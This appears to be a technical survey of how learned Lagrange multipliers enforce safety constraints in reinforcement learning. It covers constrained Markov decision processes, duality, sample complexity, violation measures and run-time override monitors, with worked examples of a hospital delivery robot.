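# Lagrange multipliers learned from samples: whether they enforce safety constraints in reinforcement learning, and how the number of constraints affects the sample cost

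## Constrained decision problems and Lagrange multipliers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep damage, energy use or some other harm below a stated limit. One common way to impose such limits uses Lagrange multipliers, which come from the mathematics of optimisation. The agent trains on its reward minus a penalty for each kind of harm, and the multiplier sets how large that penalty is per unit of harm. The training procedure raises the multiplier when the harm exceeds its limit and lowers it when the harm stays under. The right multipliers don't have to be known beforehand, because the procedure learns them from data. Whether the trained agent obeys its limits is a separate question from how much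 more data is needed to learn the multipliers as the number of limits grows.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A robot that delivers parcels in a hospital is always in some *state*, which records its position, its battery charge, what it carries and who is nearby. It takes an *action*, such as driving on or waiting, and a new state follows. The problem is a *Markov decision process* because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action. Each action also brings a *reward*, such as one point for a delivered parcel. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high total reward.

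Most papers shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a parcel delivered 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 points today. The expected total is

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Other papers add up undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps (the horizon, $H$), or take the long-run average per step.

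A robot that maximises $J_r$ alone will cut corners, some of them literally. So the designer adds *costs*: $c_1$ is 1 whenever the robot bumps into something, $c_2$ is the energy a step uses, and $c_3$ is the noise it makes at night. Each cost has an expected total $J_{c_i}(\pi)$, computed just as for reward, and a *budget* $d_i$ that this total may not exceed. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the general form. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, has $m$ such costs, and the task is

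$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

For the hospital robot, $m = 3$. The budgets are in discounted units. A robot that collides with something at a steady rate of once every 200 steps has an expected discounted collision cost of $0.005/(1-0.99) = 0.5$, so a designer who accepts that rate sets $d_1 = 0.5$. The budget limits only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally have a night with many more collisions.

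A policy that keeps within all $m$ budgets is *feasible*. Strict feasibility allows no overshoot, while relaxed feasibility allows a small one. Kushwaha and colleagues note that linear programming finds the best feasible policy when the transition probabilities are known and there are few states. Hospitals don't meet these conditions, so the agent has to learn from experience how the building behaves, and most learning methods can only maximise a single number.

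### Prices in place of limits

The Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into one with a single number to maximise. Give each cost a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and write

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

*Lagrangian relaxation* replaces each constraint with a term in the objective. It subtracts $\lambda_i$ for each unit by which cost $i$ exceeds its budget $d_i$, and adds $\lambda_i$ for each unit by which the cost falls below it. The budgets do not depend on the policy, so for fixed multipliers $\lambda_i$ the best policy is the one that maximises the penalised reward $r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(s,a)$. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to this reward.

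The *dual function* $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ is the best value of the relaxed problem for given multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$. It is never below the constrained optimum, because the best feasible policy keeps all its costs within their limits, so the multiplier terms cannot lower its score, and the maximum over all policies is at least as high. Every choice of multipliers therefore gives an upper bound on what a feasible policy can achieve. Choosing the multipliers that make this bound smallest gives the problem $\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in this form for a single cost.

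Suppose the robot has two routes and noise is the only constraint, with a budget of 1. The corridor past the wards earns a reward of 10 with 4 units of noise, and a detour through the basement earns 6 with none. With multiplier $\lambda$, the corridor scores $10 - 3\lambda$ and the detour $6 + \lambda$, and $g(\lambda)$ is the larger of the two. It falls from 10 at $\lambda = 0$ to its minimum of 7 at $\lambda = 1$, then rises to 8 at $\lambda = 2$. The bound is exact here, because a feasible policy can earn at most 7, by taking the corridor on one delivery in four. In other problems it stays above the optimum by a *duality gap*. The usual guarantees also require a *Slater margin*, the amount by which some policy stays under every budget at once (here 1, from the detour).

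Finding the best prices takes no more than repeated correction. For a fixed policy the Lagrangian is a straight line in $\lambda$, so $g$ is the upper envelope of many lines and has the shape of a bowl. Its slope in the direction of $\lambda_i$ is $d_i - J_{c_i}(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the best policy at the current prices. Walking downhill gives the *multiplier update*

$$\lambda_i \;\leftarrow\; \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_i + \alpha\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\big)\big\},$$

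with a step size $\alpha > 0$. A cost over budget pushes its own price up, a cost under budget lets the price sink, and the floor at zero keeps a price from turning into a subsidy for harm.

Whether this update converges depends on the step size. Fisher (1985), in *An Applications Oriented Guide to Lagrangian Relaxation*, ran it on a small problem with 10 units of a single priced resource, where the best price is 1. With a fixed step of 1, the price alternated between 0 and 2 forever. When each step was half the previous one, the price converged to 1, but when each was a third of the previous one, it stalled at about 1/3. A sufficient condition for convergence is that the steps go to zero while their sum grows without limit, so that the price can settle but can still move as far as necessary.

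Fisher could solve the Lagrangian problem exactly at each step, but a reinforcement learning agent cannot. It estimates $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ from a limited number of runs, usually while the policy is still in training. The multipliers are learned from these estimates, so they are noisy.

### Ascent in one literature, descent in another

Papers that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward describe the same multiplier update as ascent rather than descent. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2015) updates the policy by descent and the multiplier by ascent. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) also use ascent in *Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*. They study mixed integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some decisions must be yes or no, and minimise an expense $c^\top x$ subject to the requirements $Ax \ge b$. They weight the shortfall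 $b - Ax$ by the multipliers and add it to the expense, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the true one, and the best multipliers make that bound as high as possible.

The multipliers are the same in both papers. If the reward is the negative of the quantity being minimised, the minimising paper's dual function is the negative of the maximising paper's, so ascending the first is equivalent to descending the second.

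| | Maximise reward $J_r$ | Minimise expense $J_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | $J_r - \sum_i \lambda_i (J_{c_i} - d_i)$ | $J_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i (J_{c_i} - d_i)$ |
| Dual function | maximum over policies, an upper bound, convex | minimum over policies, a lower bound, concave |
| Slope in $\lambda_i$ | $d_i - J_{c_i}$ | $J_{c_i} - d_i$ |
| Step on the dual function | descent | ascent |
| Price of a cost over budget | rises | rises |

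In the last row, "stochastic gradient ascent on the multipliers" means that after each sample, the multiplier on a cost increases if that cost is over its limit, whether the dual function is written to be maximized or minimized. Le and colleagues write $\pi$ for the multipliers and $s$ for their number, where reinforcement learning uses $\lambda$ and $m$.

### Coupling constraints

In integer programming, prices are useful mainly because they split a problem into parts that can be solved separately. A *coupling constraint* links such parts, and the standard example is vehicle routing, which Le and colleagues work through. A fleet of trucks must serve a set of customers at the least total travel cost. Most of the rules apply to each truck separately: it starts and ends at the depot, it leaves every customer it reaches, and its load stays within its capacity. But exactly one truck must visit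 each customer, so one cannot plan any truck's route without knowing the others' routes.

Let $v_{ik}$ be 1 if truck $k$ visits customer $i$ and 0 otherwise. The linking rule says $\sum_k v_{ik} = 1$ for every customer. Relaxation drops the rule, adds $\sum_i \lambda_i\big(\sum_k v_{ik} - 1\big)$ to the travel cost, and regroups the terms by truck:

$$\sum_k \Big(\text{travel cost of truck } k + \sum_i \lambda_i v_{ik}\Big) - \sum_i \lambda_i.$$

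Each bracket involves a single truck. With 20 trucks and 500 customers, the large problem splits into 20 small ones that a computer can solve in parallel. This requires finding 500 multipliers, one for each coupling constraint, regardless of the number of trucks.

These multipliers can be negative because each customer must get exactly one visit. If no truck visits a customer, the update lowers that customer's multiplier until it acts as a reward large enough to attract one. If two trucks visit, the update raises the multiplier until one of them does better elsewhere. For "at most" constraints, such as a safety budget, the multiplier stays at zero or above.

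A safety budget also links decisions in far-apart states, though less visibly. The hospital robot's energy budget covers a whole stretch of operation, so a detour now leaves less energy for later. Once a Lagrange multiplier penalizes each step for its energy use, the running total of energy used no longer matters and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

### From integer programming to constrained agents

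Researchers used prices to guide calculations before the method was named Lagrangian relaxation. Fisher (2004), in *Comments on “The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems”*, recalls encountering the idea as a graduate student in the decomposition method that George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe had published in 1961, an algorithm that imitates the way prices match supply with demand in a market. Fisher applied it to factory scheduling by charging jobs for machine time. In Fisher's account, Lagrangian relaxation itself began in 1970 with Michael Held and Richard Karp's algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, and Arthur Geoffrion named it in 1974. Geoffrion (2010), in *Lagrangian Relaxation for Integer Programming*, cites a 1966 paper that Geoffrion wrote with R. Brooks on using linear programming to find the multipliers that Hugh Everett had proposed.

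Fisher observed in his 1981 survey, *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems*, that many hard integer programs are easy problems complicated by a fairly small set of side constraints. In 1985 he reported that a relaxation algorithm for scheduling tank trucks at Air Products had cut the company's distribution expenses by about $2 million a year.

Derman and Veinott (1972) studied constrained Markov decision problems in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, using the Dantzig–Wolfe method to find policies that minimise a long-run average cost under linear constraints. Multipliers in the present sense appear in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, where Beutler and Ross (1985) subtracted $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward at each step and solved the resulting unconstrained problem for every $\lambda$. They proved that the average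 cost of the optimal policy for each $\lambda$ never rises as $\lambda$ increases, which makes $\lambda$ usable for controlling the cost. They also found that the best feasible policy may have to choose at random between two simpler ones, with unequal probabilities, as the robot did with its two routes. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* showed that with $K$ constraints, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most $K$ states.

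Eitan Altman's 1999 book gathered the theory under the name constrained Markov decision process, and papers on safe reinforcement learning still use its definition. All this work assumed a known model. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, applied multipliers to an agent that learns under several constraints at once. In an actor–critic algorithm, the actor holds the policy and the critic estimates how good the policy is. Large problems require function approximation, which replaces a table of every state with a formula that has adjustable parameters.

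### What counts as a sample

The *sample complexity* of a learning method is the number of samples $N$ it needs before its error falls below a chosen level $\varepsilon$. Theorems often state the error after $N$ samples instead. If the error is at most $C/\sqrt{N}$, then $N = C^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, and halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times the data. The number of constraints $m$ affects this bound through $C$. If $C$ grew in proportion to $m$, doubling $m$ would require four times as many samples for the same error.

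None of this arithmetic says what a sample is, and papers on learned multipliers mean at least three different things by it.

Le and colleagues treat each sample as a *problem instance*, a complete optimisation problem with its own costs, requirements and limits, drawn from a distribution of similar problems. In routing, an instance might be one day's demand on a fixed road network. The learner sees $N$ past days and looks for one set of multipliers that will do well on future days. Their algorithm solves an entire relaxed problem for each sample it uses.

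In much of the theory of constrained reinforcement learning, a sample is one *state transition*, in which the agent acts and observes the next state, the reward and the costs. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, estimate the policy and multiplier updates from transitions along one unbroken trajectory. Ganesh, Mondal and colleagues (2025) also count samples as time steps, and prove that constraint violation after $T$ steps shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ when the learner knows the mixing time, which is how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

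The third unit is the *episode*, a complete run from a starting state to the end of the horizon. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns from a fixed dataset of episodes that an earlier policy collected. Episodes are the natural unit when the budget covers a whole run. In the locomotion tasks of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it exceeds a speed threshold, and an example budget allows an expected total of 25 per episode. One transition records only whether the robot was speeding at that step, so a single sample of the total cost requires a full episode.

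The same data can give very different counts. If the hospital robot works 1,000 night shifts of 500 steps each, it gathers 500,000 transitions and 1,000 episodes but only one problem instance, because the building, the costs and the budgets stay the same throughout. Gathering a thousand instances would take roughly a thousand hospitals. A bound in one unit therefore can't be converted into a bound in another by multiplication. The units also differ in how their samples are related. Le and colleagues assume that their instances are independent draws from one fixed distribution, whereas each transition begins in the state where the previous one ended.

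## What it means to enforce a safety constraint

The number of samples a learner needs depends on how strictly its policy must satisfy the constraint. Enforcing a constraint can mean limiting the expected cost, as in a CMDP, making violations rare, or preventing them entirely. A policy can meet one of these definitions and fail another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, which differ mainly in which of four standards they use.

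### Four standards

Let $C=\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)$ be the total cost of one episode, without discounting, so that $J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$.

| The policy keeps within its limit | Formula |
|---|---|
| on average over episodes | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le d$ |
| with high probability | $\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{no unsafe state in the episode})\ge 1-\delta$ |
| in every episode | $\mathbb{P}_\pi(C\le d)=1$ |
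| in every state | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le \ell\big)=1$ for every step $t$ |

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability that the designer accepts, and $\ell$ is a limit on the cost of a single step.

Suppose a hospital robot has a cost budget of 25 per night shift. It incurs no cost on 99 shifts in 100, and on the other it crashes, at a cost of 2,000. Its expected cost is 20, so it meets the average budget. At this crash rate, a single crash could incur up to 100 times the budget and the robot would still meet the average. The robot meets the high-probability standard if $\delta$ is 5% but fails it if $\delta$ is 0.1%, and it fails the other two standards. *BCPPO* (2026) gives a similar example, a policy that incurs no cost in 95% of runs and a cost of $L$ in the rest, which meets the average budget $d$ whenever $0.05L \le d$.

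Another robot scrapes door frames on every shift, at a total cost of 20. The Lagrangian depends on cost only through $J_c$, so if this robot and the crashing robot earn the same reward, they get the same score under every multiplier. Testing may not reveal the crashes either. A trial of 100 shifts has a 37% chance of showing none, but a robot that works every night has less than a 3% chance of avoiding one for a year.

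Trained agents show the same gap between average and bad episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, and compared the mean cost of all episodes with the mean cost of the worst 10%. For the crashing robot, the second figure would be 200. On one task, constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each policy update directly instead of learning a multiplier, had a mean cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst 10% of episodes. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9. Two agents trained with multipliers had returns above 25 on the same task, but their mean costs of 47 and 48 exceeded the budget even on average. No algorithm kept the mean cost of its worst 10% of episodes within budget on any of the tasks.

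### Stricter standards from an average budget

A limit on average cost can guarantee safety with high probability if the designer sets it low enough. If the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, then $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$ is the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode. The probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than this number, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le\delta$ keeps that probability at or below $\delta$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for discounted costs, in which the guarantee weakens by an amount that vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1.

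This substitute is stricter than necessary. A robot that enters a forbidden ward on 0.5% of shifts and stays there for 100 steps meets a 1% standard, but its expected number of unsafe steps per shift is 0.5, fifty times the budget of 0.01.

By contrast, a budget on the share of time spent in unsafe states can be too lenient. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) rewrites high-probability constraints as requirements on the share of time spent in safe states, so that multipliers can handle them. Meeting the original share is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A robot that spends 4 of the 500 steps of every shift in the forbidden ward stays out 99.2% of the time, yet violates the constraint on every shift. The paper therefore raises the required share by a slack term.

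In theorems about learning, "with high probability" has another meaning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability is over the randomness of the learning process, and the guarantee is that every policy the learner runs has an expected cost within budget. A single run may still go over budget, so a 99.9% guarantee of this kind can hold for a policy that crashes on one shift in a hundred.

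To stay within budget in every episode, the robot has to track its accumulated cost. Wachi and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state. It starts at $\eta_0=d$ and falls by the cost of each step, $\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t-c_t$. Because costs are non-negative, the episode's total stays within $d$ exactly when each step costs no more than the remaining budget. If the cost of each action is known in advance, a controller can stay within budget by masking actions that cost more than what remains, provided at least one action is always left.

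To enforce a limit in every state, a designer could define the cost as any excess over $\ell$ and set the average budget to zero. A non-negative cost with zero expectation has probability zero of being positive, so in theory this is equivalent to a limit in every state, but sometimes no policy can meet it. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a case from building climate control, where an agent had to keep temperatures within comfort bounds. Some episodes started outside the bounds, so every policy had a positive expected violation, and the multiplier climbed to its cap of 100 in all ten runs. A positive budget would have let the multiplier settle, but it would have limited the total violation instead of the violation at each step.

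With a positive budget, the multiplier no longer distinguishes between runs that spread the same total cost differently across steps. *The Weakest Link* (2026) proves this with two runs of two steps each, both with a total cost of 2, under a rule that the running average cost may never exceed 1. One run costs 1 at each step and satisfies the rule. The other costs more than 1 at the first step, which breaks the rule, and earns slightly more reward. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the total cost lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the run that breaks the rule scores higher at every value of $\lambda$. Distinguishing the two runs would require a multiplier that varies with the state or the step.

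### Harms that average out

An average budget suits harms that add up and that a good day can offset. For example, a hospital pays for its robots' electricity by the month, so a night of heavy use does no damage if a night of light use follows. The same is true of minor delays to routine deliveries, and of wear on wheels and motors, because the accumulated load mostly determines when they next need service.

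What it means to enforce a safety constraint depends on more than the quantity being limited. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. That limit applies to each trip, so using less energy on one trip doesn't make up for running out of charge on another.

Collisions with patients, overdoses and falls from a height are poor candidates, because later restraint cannot undo them. For rare and severe harms, Kushwaha and colleagues recommend limits on the tail of the distribution, such as the mean loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Their examples include cumulative side effects of a treatment and stock shortages during sudden surges in demand. Such a limit still permits some bad episodes, and its strength depends on how small a fraction of cases it covers.

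If the cost counts crashes, a constraint on its average can keep crashes rare, since a budget of one crash per 100,000 shifts limits the probability of a crash on any shift to 1 in 100,000. But a constraint this strict is hard to learn and to check. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 shifts without a crash. If the agent updates the multiplier from a few dozen episodes, those episodes will usually contain no crashes, and the multiplier will fall.

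### Relaxed and strict feasibility

How exactly the policy must meet an average budget is a further choice. For a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible one, the theory distinguishes

$$\text{relaxed feasibility: } J_c(\pi)\le d+\varepsilon, \qquad \text{strict feasibility: } J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives the number of samples needed for relaxed and strict feasibility when there is one constraint and the learner can query a simulator at any state and action. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, relaxed feasibility takes about $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\big)$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, the same as a problem with no constraint. Strict feasibility takes about $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2\big)$, where $\zeta$ is the Slater margin, and the paper proves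 that no method can do substantially better. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) finds the same pattern for an agent that has to gather its own experience, which needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $H$ steps for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility.

The strict bound is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$, which a rough argument can explain. To ensure that the true cost stays within $d$, the learner uses a tighter budget $d-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ covers the error in its cost estimates. Tightening the budget reduces reward by roughly $\lambda^\star$ per unit, where $\lambda^\star$ is the best multiplier and can be as large as $H/\zeta$. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the learner must therefore estimate costs to within $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Because sample counts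 grow with the inverse square of the error, this requires $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as much data, or about 100 times as much for 500-step episodes and a margin of 50.

Strict feasibility is still a condition on expected cost, so the crashing robot meets it with an expected cost of 20 against a budget of 25. Vaswani and colleagues also state their guarantee for a random mixture of all the policies from the run, so individual policies in the mixture may exceed the budget.

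### Obedience during training

A policy that satisfies its safety constraints at the end of training may have violated them for most of it. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a robot that trains on a real hospital ward can cause harm while it learns. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training, after convergence, or at neither stage. Their table lists no guarantee at either stage for the widely used multiplier methods with neural networks, such as PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO.

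Theorists measure obedience over $K$ training episodes with one of two sums. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $[x]_+$ stands for $\max\{x,0\}$, then

$$\text{soft violation} = \Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+, \qquad \text{hard violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+ .$$

Overshoots and undershoots cancel in the soft sum, while the hard sum counts only overshoots. Suppose the budget is 5. The agent's first policy stands still and has a cost of 0, and its next five policies each have an expected cost of 6. The soft sum is then 0, and the hard sum is 5.

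| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Excess over budget | −5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Soft violation so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard violation so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

From the second episode on, every policy exceeds the budget and the hard violation grows each time, but the soft violation stays at zero. This can continue forever if the agent repeats the cycle. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object to letting safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, because driving overly safely in one episode does not compensate for hitting a wall in another.

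Multipliers control the soft sum almost automatically. Each update adds $\alpha\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)$ to the multiplier, and the floor at zero can only push it higher. Starting from $\lambda_1=0$ and adding up the updates therefore gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\alpha}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded without a cap that cuts off its growth, the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero or below. This does not bound hard violation, because an episode below the limit lowers the multiplier and so allows a later episode to exceed the limit. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) changes the update so that only positive estimated excesses accumulate, and with other modifications obtains a bound on hard violation that grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$.

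Such a bound means that large overshoots become rare as training goes on. It doesn't guarantee that any particular episode is safe, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*. They also distinguish the policy the algorithm returns from the one it executes, which includes random exploratory actions. Their best bounds on soft violation grow as $\sqrt{K}$ for the returned policies and as $K^{3/4}$ for the executed ones. With $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, and ignoring constants, these bounds are 100 and 1,000.

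To satisfy the constraint from the first episode onward, a learner needs prior knowledge. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) assumes that the learner already has a policy with an expected cost below the budget. The learner then tries only policies that stay within budget under a pessimistic estimate of their cost. Mestres and colleagues also start from a safe policy. At each update, they choose the direction closest to the one that improves reward fastest, subject to a condition on the estimated cost. With high probability, every policy exceeds the budget by at most a small margin, which shrinks as they collect more runs per update, down to a level set by the bias of the estimates. The probability that this guarantee fails grows in proportion to the number of updates.

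### Overriding unsafe actions

When a limit applies in every state, a more direct method is to intervene before the agent crosses it. Run-time assurance does this with a monitor that checks each action and replaces a dangerous one with the action of a trusted backup controller. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent under such a monitor with an agent trained with a multiplier.

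The experiments used three simulated balancing tasks: an upright pendulum, a pole on a moving cart, and a quadrotor drone hovering in a vertical plane. The agent chooses a control input and how long to hold it before its next decision. Longer intervals earn more reward but are riskier. Before each action, a linear model predicts the tilt at the end of the interval. If the prediction exceeds a threshold (8.6° for the pendulum, 12° for the cart-pole, 9.6° for the quadrotor), the monitor substitutes the backup controller's action and the shortest interval. The agent also receives a fixed penalty for each override.

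The multiplier agent works without a monitor. It pays $\lambda$ whenever the same prediction exceeds the same threshold, and $\lambda$ rises while this happens on more than 1% of decisions. Haroon and colleagues trained both agents for a million steps with three random seeds and ran 100 test episodes per trained policy. These are the multiplier agent's results, where the best checkpoint is the saved version with the highest reward per step:

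| | Decisions with a dangerous prediction, best checkpoint | Time steps beyond the threshold, best checkpoint | Time steps beyond the threshold, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 6.21% | 7.95% | 43.49% |
| Cart-pole | 0.48% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Quadrotor | 35.45% | 35.40% | 59.35% |

The agent with the override spent no time beyond the threshold on any task. It also held its inputs for longer than the multiplier agent, whose intervals at the best checkpoint were 21% shorter on the pendulum, 52% shorter on the cart-pole and 33% shorter on the quadrotor.

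Haroon and colleagues present this as a contrast between safety in expectation and safety at every point. The first column suggests a more basic failure, because on the pendulum and the quadrotor the multiplier agent exceeded even its average budget of 1%. The cart-pole figures make the agent look safer than it was. An episode there ends as soon as the tilt passes 12°, which is also the threshold, so hardly any time beyond it can accumulate, and by the end of training many episodes did end early. The pendulum's final result varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 48.55 percentage points.

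The paper attributes the override's zero violations to the construction of the monitor, but its proof shows only that, in the linear model, no backup action increases a combined measure of distance from balance. The tilt itself can briefly grow while this measure shrinks. The proof did not apply to a fourth task, a quadrotor moving in three dimensions. That task used a different learning algorithm, and the multiplier agent had no violations there either, while holding its inputs slightly longer than the agent with the monitor. The multiplier agent's failures on the simpler tasks therefore can't be due to multipliers alone.

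Defenders of multipliers can reply that many tasks don't meet the two conditions an override requires. The monitor must detect danger before it happens, and the backup must be safe from any state in which it takes over. Balancing around a known resting point meets both conditions, but Haroon and colleagues say their method doesn't cover navigation, manipulation or systems with unknown dynamics. The monitor's model doesn't have to be exact, however. When they made the cart-pole 30% lighter than in the model, the monitor intervened on 13.91% of steps and the system stayed stable.

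Enforcement is harder when nobody can write down a test for danger. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* calls these constraints implicit, and the agent has to learn a function that judges whether an action is acceptable in a given state. Errors in that function then become errors in the monitor. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) builds an override, called a shield, on learned predictions for systems whose physical parameters the agent can't observe. If the shield finds no action it can certify as safe at some step, it takes the best-rated one from a random sample. The paper's theorem therefore bounds only the average rate of cost.

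## Whether suitable multipliers exist

Multipliers can keep an agent within an average budget only if suitable values for them exist. Let $P^\star$ be the highest reward of any feasible policy, and let $D^\star=\min_{\lambda\ge 0} g(\lambda)$ be the lowest upper bound on $P^\star$ that the dual function $g$ gives. The duality gap $D^\star-P^\star$ is never negative. When it is zero, *strong duality* holds, and the multipliers $\lambda^\star$ that attain the minimum give the relaxed problem the same optimal value as the constrained one.

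Strong duality usually comes from concavity, meaning that the average of two solutions has a value at least as high as the average of their values. Expected reward is not concave in the policy. Suppose the hospital robot earns 1 point for a delivery, which requires it to take the lift and then turn left. Policy A always does both and policy B does neither, so their average reward is 1/2. A policy that averages their action probabilities takes the lift half the time and turns left half the time, so it delivers on only a quarter of its trips. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers non-concavity a possible obstacle to multiplier methods but dismisses it because the duality gap is still zero.

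### A linear program in visit frequencies

The averaging works if it is done on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. For a policy $\pi$, let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The *visit frequency* of this state-action pair is

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big].$$

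The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so $\rho$ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. The expected reward is then

$$J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

and each cost has the same form. All of them are linear in $\rho$.

Non-negative numbers $\rho(s,a)$ are the visit frequencies of some policy exactly when they balance in every state:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a').$$

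Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving there from $s'$ after action $a'$. The left side is how often the agent is in $s$, and the right side is how often it starts or arrives there. These equations are linear, and the $m$ budgets add $m$ linear inequalities, so the CMDP is a linear program. A linear program with a finite optimum has no duality gap. This is still true in Lagrangian relaxation, where only the budgets get multipliers and the balance equations remain constraints.

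Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ recovers the policy. Averaging the visit frequencies of A and B gives a new policy that takes the lift on half its trips. Only A ever leaves the lift, so the new policy always turns left there, as A does. It delivers on half its trips, the average of A's and B's delivery rates.

### The zero-gap theorem

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that strong duality also holds for problems with continuous states and actions. The theorem requires that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly inside every budget (Slater's condition). It allows the policy to use any probability distribution over actions in each state.

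The proof uses $v(b)$, the best reward when the budgets are $b=(b_1,\dots,b_m)$. Given the best policies for two sets of budgets, some third policy has the average of their visit frequencies, and therefore the average of their rewards and costs. This policy meets the average budgets, so $v$ at those budgets is at least the average of the two values. That makes $v$ concave, even though reward is not concave in the policy.

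A concave function has a plane that touches it at the actual budgets $d$ and never lies below it. The slopes of this plane are the multipliers:

$$v(b)\le v(d)+\sum_i\lambda_i^\star(b_i-d_i)\quad\text{for all } b.$$

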